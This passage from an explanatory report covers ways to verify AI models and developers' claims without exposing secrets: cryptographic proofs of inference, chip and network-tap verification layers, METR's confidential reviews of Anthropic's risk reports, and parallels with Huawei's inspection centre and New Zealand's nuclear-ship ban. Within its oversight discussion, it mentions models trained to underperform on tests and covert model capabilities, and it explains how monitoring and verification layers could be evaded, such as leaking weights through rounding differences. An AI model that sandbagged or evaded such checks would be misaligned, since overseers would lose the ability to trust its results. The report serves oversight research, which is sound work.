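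The regulator now sends the question (1, 2). The developer replies that the score is 2×1 + 3×2 = 8, and combines its random numbers in the same way to get 4×1 + 5×2 = 14. To check the reply, the regulator makes two calculations, again keeping only remainders:

- From the commitment: *A*¹ × *B*² = 2 × 144 = 288, which leaves 12.
- From the reply: 2⁸ × 3¹⁴, which also leaves 12.

The two match, so the committed model scored 8, and the regulator grants it access. If the developer had claimed a score of 7 with the same 14, the second calculation would have left 6. The check works because multiplying powers adds their exponents, which lets the regulator do the model's arithmetic on the sealed numbers.

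The regulator still doesn't know the weights, since 4 and 2, or 6 and 1, would also have given a score of 8. Anyone could break a commitment with numbers this small, but real systems use problems too large for any known computer to solve. The answer to a second question could let the regulator solve for both weights with school algebra. That information would come from the answers themselves, not from the proof. Distillation exploits the same kind of leak in real models, and a proof about a model's answers can't prevent it.

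A real model also contains steps that aren't simple sums. The developer's software, the prover, writes out the whole calculation as a very large system of equations, and the verifier checks random combinations of them. A false step anywhere will almost certainly make this check fail. Solberg (2026) calculates in *Sable* that, under the usual cryptographic assumptions, the chance of one such system accepting a false proof is about 1 in 10³¹.

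### What proofs cost in late 2026

These proofs used to be far too slow for large models. An older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a single run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 in tests for *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Another, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

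Anthropic released a much faster prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the prototype proves about 110 tokens per second for the same Llama model on one H100. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. Producing a proof took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

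| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s for one run | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 s for 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | 17 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s | No |

FlashProve's model, Maverick, uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so it exceeds the other models by less than its total size suggests. Sable can prove up to 16,384 tokens at once and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. But each proof leaks a little information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public.

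FlashProve adds too much overhead for a developer to prove every answer. A regulator could instead require the developer to record a commitment to all its answers, then choose some at random for proof. Choosing 3,000 gives a 95% chance of catching a developer that used a different model for one answer in 1,000. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in about eight hours, and the regulator could check them in about 14 hours. A cryptographic proof would fail if even one weight were different, so it would also detect a switch to a previous release, which API-TAIL tends to miss.

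This calculation assumes short requests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. At 110 tokens per second, a single H100 would need about eight days to prove that many, which a regulator might well accept, but the FlashProve prototype can't handle more than 1,024 tokens of context.

The proofs also require exact arithmetic. Ordinary AI software rounds its numbers in ways that vary with the hardware and the other requests it is handling, so the prover uses a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 agrees with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary answers matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. An honest developer could therefore fail a strict check, but a looser check gives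 weaker assurance.

The cleanest solution is for the developer to sell the whole-number version and for the verifier to test that same version. Customers might not lose much, since two other Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests after Solberg converted them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead tries to leave the developer's normal software unchanged, including its random choices. That prototype needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the mathematical argument that it hides the weights is still incomplete.

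FlashProve takes the committed weights and a prompt and returns an answer with its proof. The verifier doesn't need to trust the developer or a chip manufacturer, but does need to trust the software. The Anthropic team proved in Lean, a program for checking mathematics, that the protocol is secure, but did not prove this for the fast code that people would run. Infobae adds that FlashProve doesn't hide the model's architecture, and that the time it takes to produce a proof could leak information about the weights.

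*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a check that needs less computation. It tests randomly chosen paths through the model's calculation, and a client can check a proof in about 12 milliseconds. But each proof includes some of the model's weights, so a developer that wants to keep its weights secret would have to limit how many proofs it gave out.

Developers can also prove claims about how a model was trained. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) showed how to commit to a dataset and a model, then prove that training on that data produced that model. An auditor could then check for copyrighted works without seeing the rest of the data. The models were small image classifiers and recommender systems. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies proofs of training to language models of up to 13 billion parameters, and proving takes 16 to 131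 seconds for a 512-token challenge. A regulator in the hacking case might one day use such a proof to confirm that a developer had filtered exploits out of its training data, although someone would still have to decide what counts as an exploit.

### Six layers for checking an international rule

A commitment covers the models a developer declares, but the developer may have others. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem. According to Baker, inspections that focused on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones, although other countries discovered the weapons programmes or their owners abandoned them before any produced a bomb.

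*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scheme for verifying compliance with rules between states that may be determined to cheat. It covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for months. The verifier has to answer four questions: whether the declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, whether they have the properties the rule requires, whether known data centres are doing anything else, and whether hidden ones exist. The scheme would use six kinds of evidence, each of which, if fully developed, is supposed to be enough to verify compliance on its own.

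| Layer | How it could expose a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Technical problems remain, and the chip supplier may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare them with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
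| Analog sensors | Power meters help estimate the total computing, and trusted machines repeat samples of the declared work | Someone has to build and install the sensors and the trusted machines |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | A few loyal accomplices may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between staff accounts | Staff may lie well |
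| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

States could start whistleblower programmes and interviews with fairly little preparation because neither needs new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the chip, network and sensor layers until engineers solve a long list of problems. The confidential computing that enclaves rely on is already on sale, but most of the other technology exists only as research or designs.

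*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one design for the chip layer, known as flexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case and inspect everything that goes in or out of the chip. It could report that a model had scored below some limit on a hacking test without revealing anything else about the model. With different settings, it could stop a training run once the score passed the limit. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its signing key.

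FlexHEGs would have to withstand governments with physical possession of the chips. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of overseeing AI models in use and judged that none would be adequate against a highly capable state running the model. Some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but Ansari found those 15 ready only for use when whoever runs the model cooperates.

### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

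Rival states may never agree on a chip that both trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a network tap that doesn't need such a chip. A device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would hash the contents of the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer kept the traffic. Later the verifier would pick some hashes, and the developer would have to send the matching data to a secure facility. Machines there would repeat the declared work and check that it gave the same result.

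The design includes optical splitters so that each side can check what the other's equipment is doing. These are pieces of glass that send a copy of the light in one fibre down a second fibre. The developer uses one to confirm that the verifier receives only hashes, and the verifier uses another to confirm that the developer's equipment hasn't altered the hashes. Like the bubble detectors, the splitters are simple enough to check, and neither side has to trust the other's processors.

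A developer could still hide messages in the traffic, for example in the reference numbers that computers attach to data packets. The device would overwrite these with random numbers. If either side chose the random numbers, it could use them to signal, so each side would first commit to a number, and the device would combine the two after both sides had revealed them.

The biggest remaining leak is in the AI's answers. Because rounding varies, a verifier that repeats the work has to tolerate small differences, and a developer could use them to smuggle out about 0.1 bits of information per token. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact arithmetic like that used in Sable and FlashProve would prevent most of this leakage.

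Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 million bits a second. A typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. They point to existing equipment that performs parts of the job at full speed, and estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their design assumes that someone is guarding the building, because a hidden radio or an extra cable would bypass the device completely.

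### What a valid proof leaves open

If the regulator in the hacking case runs 300 questions in an enclave and the model fails them all, the attestation can show that result, but not that the questions were hard enough or that the verifier elicited the model's best performance. Baker and colleagues make the same point about treaties, where proving that a model scored below a limit doesn't prove that the limit addresses the danger. Petrie and colleagues add that a developer might train a model to do badly on tests, and that checking for this without seeing private information would be very difficult.

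Keeping a test secret can make its flaws harder to spot. Gemini's developer never saw the questions in the 2026 pilot, so it could not have pointed out a faulty one. A verifier that receives only a score from an enclave also can't check the transcripts for signs of cheating, so it should probably ask for the full answers, as AVERI did.

All these methods also need the developer to load the weights, publish the commitment, run the prover or allow the taps. Some developers may want to cooperate. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) notes that proofs of which model is running would help a company detect tampering by its own staff. An unwilling developer can refuse, but Baker and colleagues observe that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that a treaty could make the refusal itself a violation.

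A regulator that offers an enclave test can also infer more from a developer's refusal, because the developer can no longer object that the regulator has nowhere safe to keep the weights. Developers of the largest models can still truthfully object that nobody has yet shown such a test working at that size.

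## Relying on an outside reviewer who sees the secrets

Enclaves and cryptographic proofs can't yet handle a long hacking test on the largest models, so a developer that wants to be believed has to show its secrets to somebody, usually an outside reviewer. The reviewer reads the confidential material and publishes a conclusion, but not the evidence behind it. Accountants have long checked companies' books in much the same way. In the hacking case, the regulator would get a statement that someone competent had read the full test transcripts and agreed that the model can't give substantial help.

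Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this arrangement with the commercial reasons developers usually give for secrecy, and adds that some of the information would help attackers.

### What makes a conclusion worth having

A reviewer's approval is weak evidence of safety if the reviewer would also approve unsafe systems. Suppose 40 of 100 systems are safe, and a reviewer approves all of those and one in ten of the unsafe ones. Of the 46 approved systems, 87% are safe. If the reviewer instead approves half of the unsafe systems, only 57% of the approved systems are safe. If 90 of the 100 systems were safe, the figures would be 99% and 95%, so a poor reviewer does the most damage when unsafe systems are common.

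Reviewers who depend on the developer may be reluctant to find problems. Anthropic therefore says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But even an independent reviewer will miss things if the developer chooses all the documents. If the developer can also veto publication, the regulator hears only the findings the developer approves.

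The reviewer also has to say what it looked at and how sure it is, because a reviewer who spent a week reading a summary and one who spent three months searching the raw logs might both report that the risk is low.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. The middle tier lets evaluators see more and publish without approval, but Anthropic can make redactions, which the evaluators may publicly challenge. The top tier adds access similar to an employee's. METR is in this tier, and six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the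 model's architecture. Days before Anthropic announced these terms, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR carried out its best-known review on older and weaker terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of a report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

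The chapter they reviewed covers the risk that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend while doing work in which it could cause serious harm. The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic's precautions would probably stop known misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

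Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A gatekeeper who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would be misled. The agreement rests on the argument that the models are unable to cause the harm in question, which weakens as models become more capable. The models it covers were already three months old when the review came out on 20 October.

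METR's reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is about the best evidence there is that confidential review adds something, because nobody could have learned it from the public report. But outsiders still can't see the examples, so they can't judge whether METR drew the right conclusion.

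Another chapter, on AI that speeds up AI research, had a similar gap. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. It described this estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

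In both chapters, the withheld material was less reassuring than the published material, as we would expect from the economic argument about silence. But two chapters from one company are a small sample, and a reviewer is more likely to mention a gap if it matters.

METR had judged a developer's conclusion separately from its argument before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which used a staff survey to argue that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, which a reviewer with only the developer's report would not have had.

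Anthropic has given METR much deeper access since METR's first review for the company. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts. For a review in early 2026, METR saw five passages that were missing from the public version. From August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

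METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The report discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish only a table describing in general terms what it had seen. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster.

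METR's lightweight review in October had no redactions, while its deep assessment in November had a great many. Some of this increase is probably unavoidable, because a reviewer who sees more secrets learns more that it can't publish.

### Assurance levels

Gatekeepers need a way to tell a light review from a deep one. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. At higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's word and examine more of the company.

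| Level | What the auditor can say | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold up, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Whether the company as a whole manages its risks, using more non-public information and fewer of its own statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
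| AAL-3 | The same, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

METR's October review relied on the developer's own account, so it is hard to place above AAL-1. The November assessment came closer to AAL-2 in its access but covered a much narrower question than an AAL-2 audit would. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Brundage's group says auditors should be able to see how developers allocate computing power.

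A regulator could specify one of these levels in its rule to give "reviewed by an independent expert" a fixed meaning. Any such rule would still depend on trust for now, because only an audit at the top level could rule out serious deception, and nobody can yet carry one out.

Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to list its assumptions and to expire automatically when any of them stops being true. In the hacking case, a review might name the model version and the tools the model could use, and expire when the developer retrained the model. Otherwise a developer could keep quoting a favourable review of a model it no longer sells.

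### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

Britain has tried confidential review of secret software for much longer. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in 2010 under an arrangement with the British government, which worried that Huawei's equipment might give China a way into Britain's phone networks. The centre belongs to a company whose indirect parent is Huawei, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report* (2021). Its staff held British security clearances. Huawei gave them source code and equipment, and they searched the code for weaknesses and reported their findings to Huawei and the authorities.

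From 2014, an Oversight Board led by British intelligence officials judged each year how much reassurance this work gave. In its *2016 Annual Report*, the HCSEC Oversight Board advised the government that the centre had provided assurance that the risks from Huawei's equipment were "sufficiently mitigated". The board's *2018 Annual Report* offered "only limited assurance".

One reason was that the inspectors could not show that they had read the right code. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file that the equipment runs. The inspectors had the source code, but to check that it matched the binaries in the phone networks, they needed to compile it themselves and compare the results.

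This comparison works only if the same source code always produces the same file. A different compiler version, or a time stamp added during the build, can change the file even if the source is unchanged. The inspectors then can't tell a harmless difference from a hidden alteration. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, wanted repeatable builds for every Huawei product deployed in the UK, according to the passage of the 2018 report that Commsrisk quotes. Eight years after the inspectors' centre opened, they still could not routinely make the comparison.

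The board also found that Huawei had poor control over software from other suppliers, even where security depended on it. Capacity Media noted that long-term support for some of this software would end in 2020.

The matching problem should be easier for AI, because developers copy a model's weights instead of compiling them, and a fingerprint of the file can show whether two copies are identical. But nobody can read a model's weights the way a Huawei inspector could read source code, so a reviewer with the right file may still not know what the model will do.

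The board gave limited assurance again in 2019, though it did not blame the defects on Chinese state interference, Li and Soo reported in the *South China Morning Post*. In 2020 Ernst & Young audited the centre's ability to work independently of Huawei's headquarters and found no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. The centre's technical skills had also improved, but in its sixth report, the *2020 Annual Report*, the board could still give only limited assurance. A year later, Total Telecom reported that the board had found "no overall improvement" in Huawei's software engineering and security quality over three years, despite considerable progress in some areas.

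The board publicly criticised Huawei for years, which suggests that the centre did not hide problems even though Huawei owned it. The reviewers had the access and skill to find defects, but they could not make Huawei fix them. A finding of "limited assurance" did not trigger any penalty or change of default, and phone companies went on using the equipment.

In July 2020 the government barred operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was American sanctions, announced in May, that cut Huawei off from chips made with US technology. The NCSC concluded that it could not be confident in products that Huawei would have to redesign around other chips. The United States had also been pressing its allies to exclude the company. The inspectors' findings were part of the background, but the board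 had been offering limited assurance since 2018, and the government had still decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply a restricted share of the network.

### Payment, access and checking the reviewer

The most obvious objection is that the developer may pay the reviewer. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. METR is funded by donations and refuses payment, but it accepts free tokens from the developers it works with, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

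SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay points out that tokens are the main product developers sell, and that METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The essay is polemical, and the tokens METR spends on examining Anthropic are closer to a cost of the review than to a fee. It is harder to say that of tokens for METR's other research. In the November assessment, METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed that person's work.

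Brundage and colleagues suggest compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, other ways of paying auditors, and standard contracts that would stop a company from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain work if audits became common.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to use federally funded research centres would deal with payment more thoroughly, because the centres' agreements with their government sponsors restrict work for anyone else. The candidates include MITRE and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which have experience in AI and cybersecurity. The procedure would follow FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services, in which an outside assessor examines the service before an agency decides whether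 to approve it. This outside assessment would take extra time and money.

But a research centre still needs the developer to grant it access, and under Executive Order 14409 a developer can decline. METR has the same problem and acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. SE Gyges contrasts this with bank supervisors, whom a bank cannot turn away. METR has published harsh findings anyway, which counts in its favour, but a reader can't tell whether a reviewer whose access was not at risk would have been harsher. A regulator can reduce the problem by appointing the reviewer itself, as the European Commission can, and by treating a refusal to admit that reviewer as a refusal to give evidence.

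Outsiders couldn't check whether a reviewer had reasoned well, even if the reviewer had better funding and guaranteed access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that reviewers should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that a reviewer wasn't lying, but they could judge its reasoning and see which reviewers were competent. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, adds that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, so publishing more evidence would be more useful than issuing more verdicts.

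This is a good standard for reviewers, but meeting it requires what developers most want to avoid. METR could not meet it in its own November assessment because of Anthropic's redactions. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, the regulator. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from reviewers that do poor work. It would be modelled on the body that Congress set up in 2002 to inspect accounting firms after Enron collapsed.

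A gatekeeper could also pay a second reviewer to read the same material. If each reviewer wrongly cleared one unsafe system in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, both would clear only one in a hundred. In practice their mistakes would often coincide, particularly if the developer chose what they both read.

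## The New Zealand ban on nuclear-armed ships

A gatekeeper sometimes has to decide whether to grant access without help from anyone who has seen the secrets. New Zealand had to do this after it closed its ports to nuclear-armed ships in 1984, because the United States, its most powerful ally, refused to say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons. American warships then stayed away for more than 30 years. The dispute is the clearest completed case of a verification condition conflicting with a "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) policy, and New Zealand has since released many of the papers behind its later decisions.

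### Why the Navy would not say

During the Cold War, American warships routinely carried nuclear bombs, depth charges, torpedoes and anti-submarine rockets. The Navy gave two reasons for not saying which ships had them, according to planning documents quoted in *Hudson River Sloop Clearwater v. Dept. of Navy* (1987), a US district court ruling. Secrecy kept an enemy from counting the weapons and working out how the Navy meant to use them. It also kept a saboteur from learning which ships had a weapon worth attacking or stealing.

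Hans Kristensen, a nuclear-weapons researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, argues in *The Neither Confirm Nor Deny Policy* (2006) that NCND mainly helped the United States get round opposition to nuclear weapons in other countries. An allied government could tell its voters that it banned nuclear weapons, and American ships could bring them in anyway, as long as the government did not ask. Kristensen traces the policy to protests at European ports in the 1950s and says the military reasons came later (*In Warming US-NZ Relations, Outdated Nuclear Policy Remains Unnecessary Irritant*). Kristensen is a critic of the policy, but the political and military explanations could both be right, since refusing to confirm or deny can keep both Soviet planners and European voters guessing.

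### The request for the USS Buchanan

David Lange's Labour Party won New Zealand's election in July 1984 after promising to ban ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power. Late that year, Washington asked to send the USS Buchanan, a 1962 destroyer that could fire nuclear anti-submarine rockets. According to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*, the ship was unlikely to be nuclear-armed, and the Americans thought it might get in without much fuss. Lange had hoped for a less ambiguous ship. Kristensen says Washington refused to send one because it wanted to test whether New Zealand would accept a ship without knowing if it carried nuclear weapons.

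New Zealand's External Intelligence Bureau had just used only public knowledge to consider how much an outsider could work out. Its report, finished on 24 December 1984, weighed evidence on both sides. The *Press* newspaper described it a year later in *Nuclear capability 'could not be predicted'*.

| Subject | Reasons to expect weapons on board | Reasons to expect none |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Ships in the huge Pacific command had to be ready to move quickly to a crisis | The South Pacific was a low priority for both superpowers |
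| Role | Nuclear weapons gave commanders more options, and a shrinking fleet had fewer ships to carry them | The Navy was unlikely to send a ship on quick-reaction duty so far from a possible crisis |
| Route | Ships usually called on their way to or from other regions | A ship making a special trip from Hawaii and back would have less need of them |
| Storage | Weapons at sea were more likely to survive a surprise attack than weapons in a depot | Security rules kept most warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them |

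The bureau concluded that nobody could give "an absolute assurance" that a particular nuclear-capable ship carried no nuclear weapons, but that experienced military staff could reach a "reasoned judgment" on the probability. The Buchanan's route was not especially reassuring, because the Navy planned to send it to exercises off Australia in March.

Lange wanted more than a likelihood that the ship carried no nuclear weapons. He also later recalled that, whatever it carried, "its arrival in New Zealand would be seen as a surrender by the government". On 4 February 1985 his government refused the visit for the second time in about a week.

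U.S. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the refusal "a serious attack" on ANZUS, the alliance between Australia, New Zealand and the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Responds Sharply to New Zealand*. Within days the United States cut its visible military and intelligence ties with New Zealand. In 1986 it formally suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under the ANZUS treaty, though the treaty remained in force.

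This was a severe response to New Zealand turning away one old destroyer. In *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985*, Cronic uses declassified CIA and National Security Council papers to show that American officials thought New Zealand had little military value but feared that more important allies would copy the ban. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear free New Zealand after Panetta comes calling* quotes a similar view, that Washington cut ties with New Zealand to warn Australia and Japan.

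### The prime minister must be "satisfied"

In September 1985 Lange offered to let U.S. ships visit without the United States saying what they carried. New Zealand would decide from its own assessments and intelligence, the Los Angeles Times' *New Zealand to Soften Stance on U.S. Ship Visits* (1985) reported. Accounts differ on whether this was a concession. Cronic writes that the original policy required each ship to confirm that it was not nuclear-armed. The NZ Herald maintains that since 1985 New Zealand had asked Washington only to accept a short statement by New Zealand's prime minister.

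Parliament wrote the arrangement into law in June 1987 by passing the *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987*. Under its section 9, the prime minister must consider all relevant information and advice before deciding on a warship's visit, and may approve it only if "satisfied that the warships will not be carrying any nuclear explosive device".

This wording makes entry depend on what the prime minister believes, and requires nothing from the visitor. New Zealand can therefore keep its ban without demanding an answer from the United States, which can stay silent without breaking New Zealand's law. A ship may not enter until the prime minister approves it. Because the Act preserves the legal immunity of foreign warships and their crews, the only penalty for silence in practice is being refused entry.

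The Act does not define how sure a prime minister must be to be "satisfied", so a prime minister can rely on the kind of reasoned judgment the intelligence bureau had described. Section 9 also mentions the country's strategic and security interests. Those interests could justify turning away an unarmed ship, but not admitting one the prime minister believed was armed. They could still lead a prime minister to accept weaker evidence that a ship was unarmed.

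Section 11 bans nuclear-powered ships regardless of what the prime minister believes. Lawmakers could write this rule more simply because navies do not usually hide how their ships are powered. When the State Department refused to say what weapons the Buchanan carried, it still said that the ship was "conventionally powered".

### Why Washington still objected

Section 9 did not end the dispute, because every decision under it would be a public statement about a particular ship. Approval would show that a close partner of the United States thought the ship carried no nuclear weapons, and refusal would suggest the opposite. As Kristensen explains, the "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) policy required the host government to keep quiet too.

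If New Zealand's officials used only public information, Soviet analysts could have reached the same conclusion by themselves. The Navy's behaviour would have revealed more, because if it respected the ban, every ship it sent would be one that carried no nuclear weapons.

Suppose a navy has 100 nuclear-capable ships, of which 50 are armed. If ten unarmed ships visit New Zealand, an enemy who trusts the ban can rule those ten out. The enemy learns little about the other 90, because the share that are armed rises only from 50% to about 56%. But if several allies adopt the same rule and 40 unarmed ships visit them, 50 of the remaining 60 are armed, or 83%. Washington therefore had a military reason, as well as a political one, to fear that the ban would spread.

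The Navy could have hidden which ships carried nuclear weapons by sending armed ships as well, but it would have had to deceive an ally. Instead, under what Kristensen calls its "one-fleet" policy, it sent no ships to places that restricted any of them. Nobody could therefore learn anything from which ships it sent, just as nobody can learn anything from an NCND reply that is the same for every ship.

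### Countries that accepted the ambiguity

Japan's government has said since 1967 that it will not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. But the Nautilus Institute's *Japan Under the US Nuclear Umbrella* describes US documents that strongly support earlier claims that American forces routinely brought them in during the Cold War. The documents also bear on suspicions that Japanese officials knowingly accepted this. In 2010 a panel appointed by Japan's foreign minister concluded that the Japanese and US governments had a tacit understanding about port calls by nuclear-armed ships. This understanding allowed the ships to visit without the formal consultation that Japan had promised its public.

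The Japanese city of Kobe enforced the same principle more strictly. In 1975 its council resolved to keep nuclear-armed ships out of the port, and American warships stopped coming.

Denmark also banned nuclear weapons in its ports in peacetime, and its governments assumed that allies complied. Kristensen's *The 1988 National Election* describes the Danish parliament's attempt to make the rule more explicit. In April 1988, parliament voted that the government must tell visiting warships about the ban. The resolution did not require captains to reply. Secretary of State George Shultz still warned, at the Danish government's request, of "extremely serious consequences" if Denmark applied it in a way that conflicted with NCND. Britain and France postponed naval visits, and the Danish prime minister called an election.

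If reporters asked what the conflict was, American officials were prepared to say that a Danish procedure might "create the assumption that a visiting ship does not carry nuclear weapons", and that even this assumption would compromise the policy of neither confirming nor denying their presence (NCND). A telegram to American embassies added that the United States gave no assurance, explicit or implicit, that it complied with other countries' bans.

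The election settled little, and afterwards Denmark reminded foreign embassies of its policy and added a sentence to each port clearance saying that it *assumed* the visit would comply with Danish rules. The sentence did not contain the word "nuclear". The United States accepted this, and a month later sent a destroyer that could carry nuclear weapons.

Neither the Danish nor the New Zealand formula makes the visitor say anything. The Danish government could assume without evidence that a ship carried no nuclear weapons, but New Zealand's prime minister needed reasons to claim to be satisfied of this. The Danish formula let ships in and gave the public almost no assurance that they complied. New Zealand's formula gave real assurance, but no American ships visited for three decades.

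Australia still accepts the ambiguity. A 2025 Australian Department of Defence briefing covers what officials should say if asked how the country knows whether visiting American submarines and bombers are nuclear-armed. It suggests that they reply that the visits are consistent with Australia's treaty obligations and that successive governments have respected NCND, but this does not answer the question.

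When New Zealand's deputy prime minister, Geoffrey Palmer, went to Washington in 1985, Shultz said he knew New Zealanders would not live with such ambivalence. Their country was small and law-abiding, with a very direct democracy. Palmer wrote in his memoir that this was the most persuasive thing any American said on the trip (quoted in Slightly Intrepid's *Neither confirm nor deny*, 2015).

### What changed before the USS Sampson came

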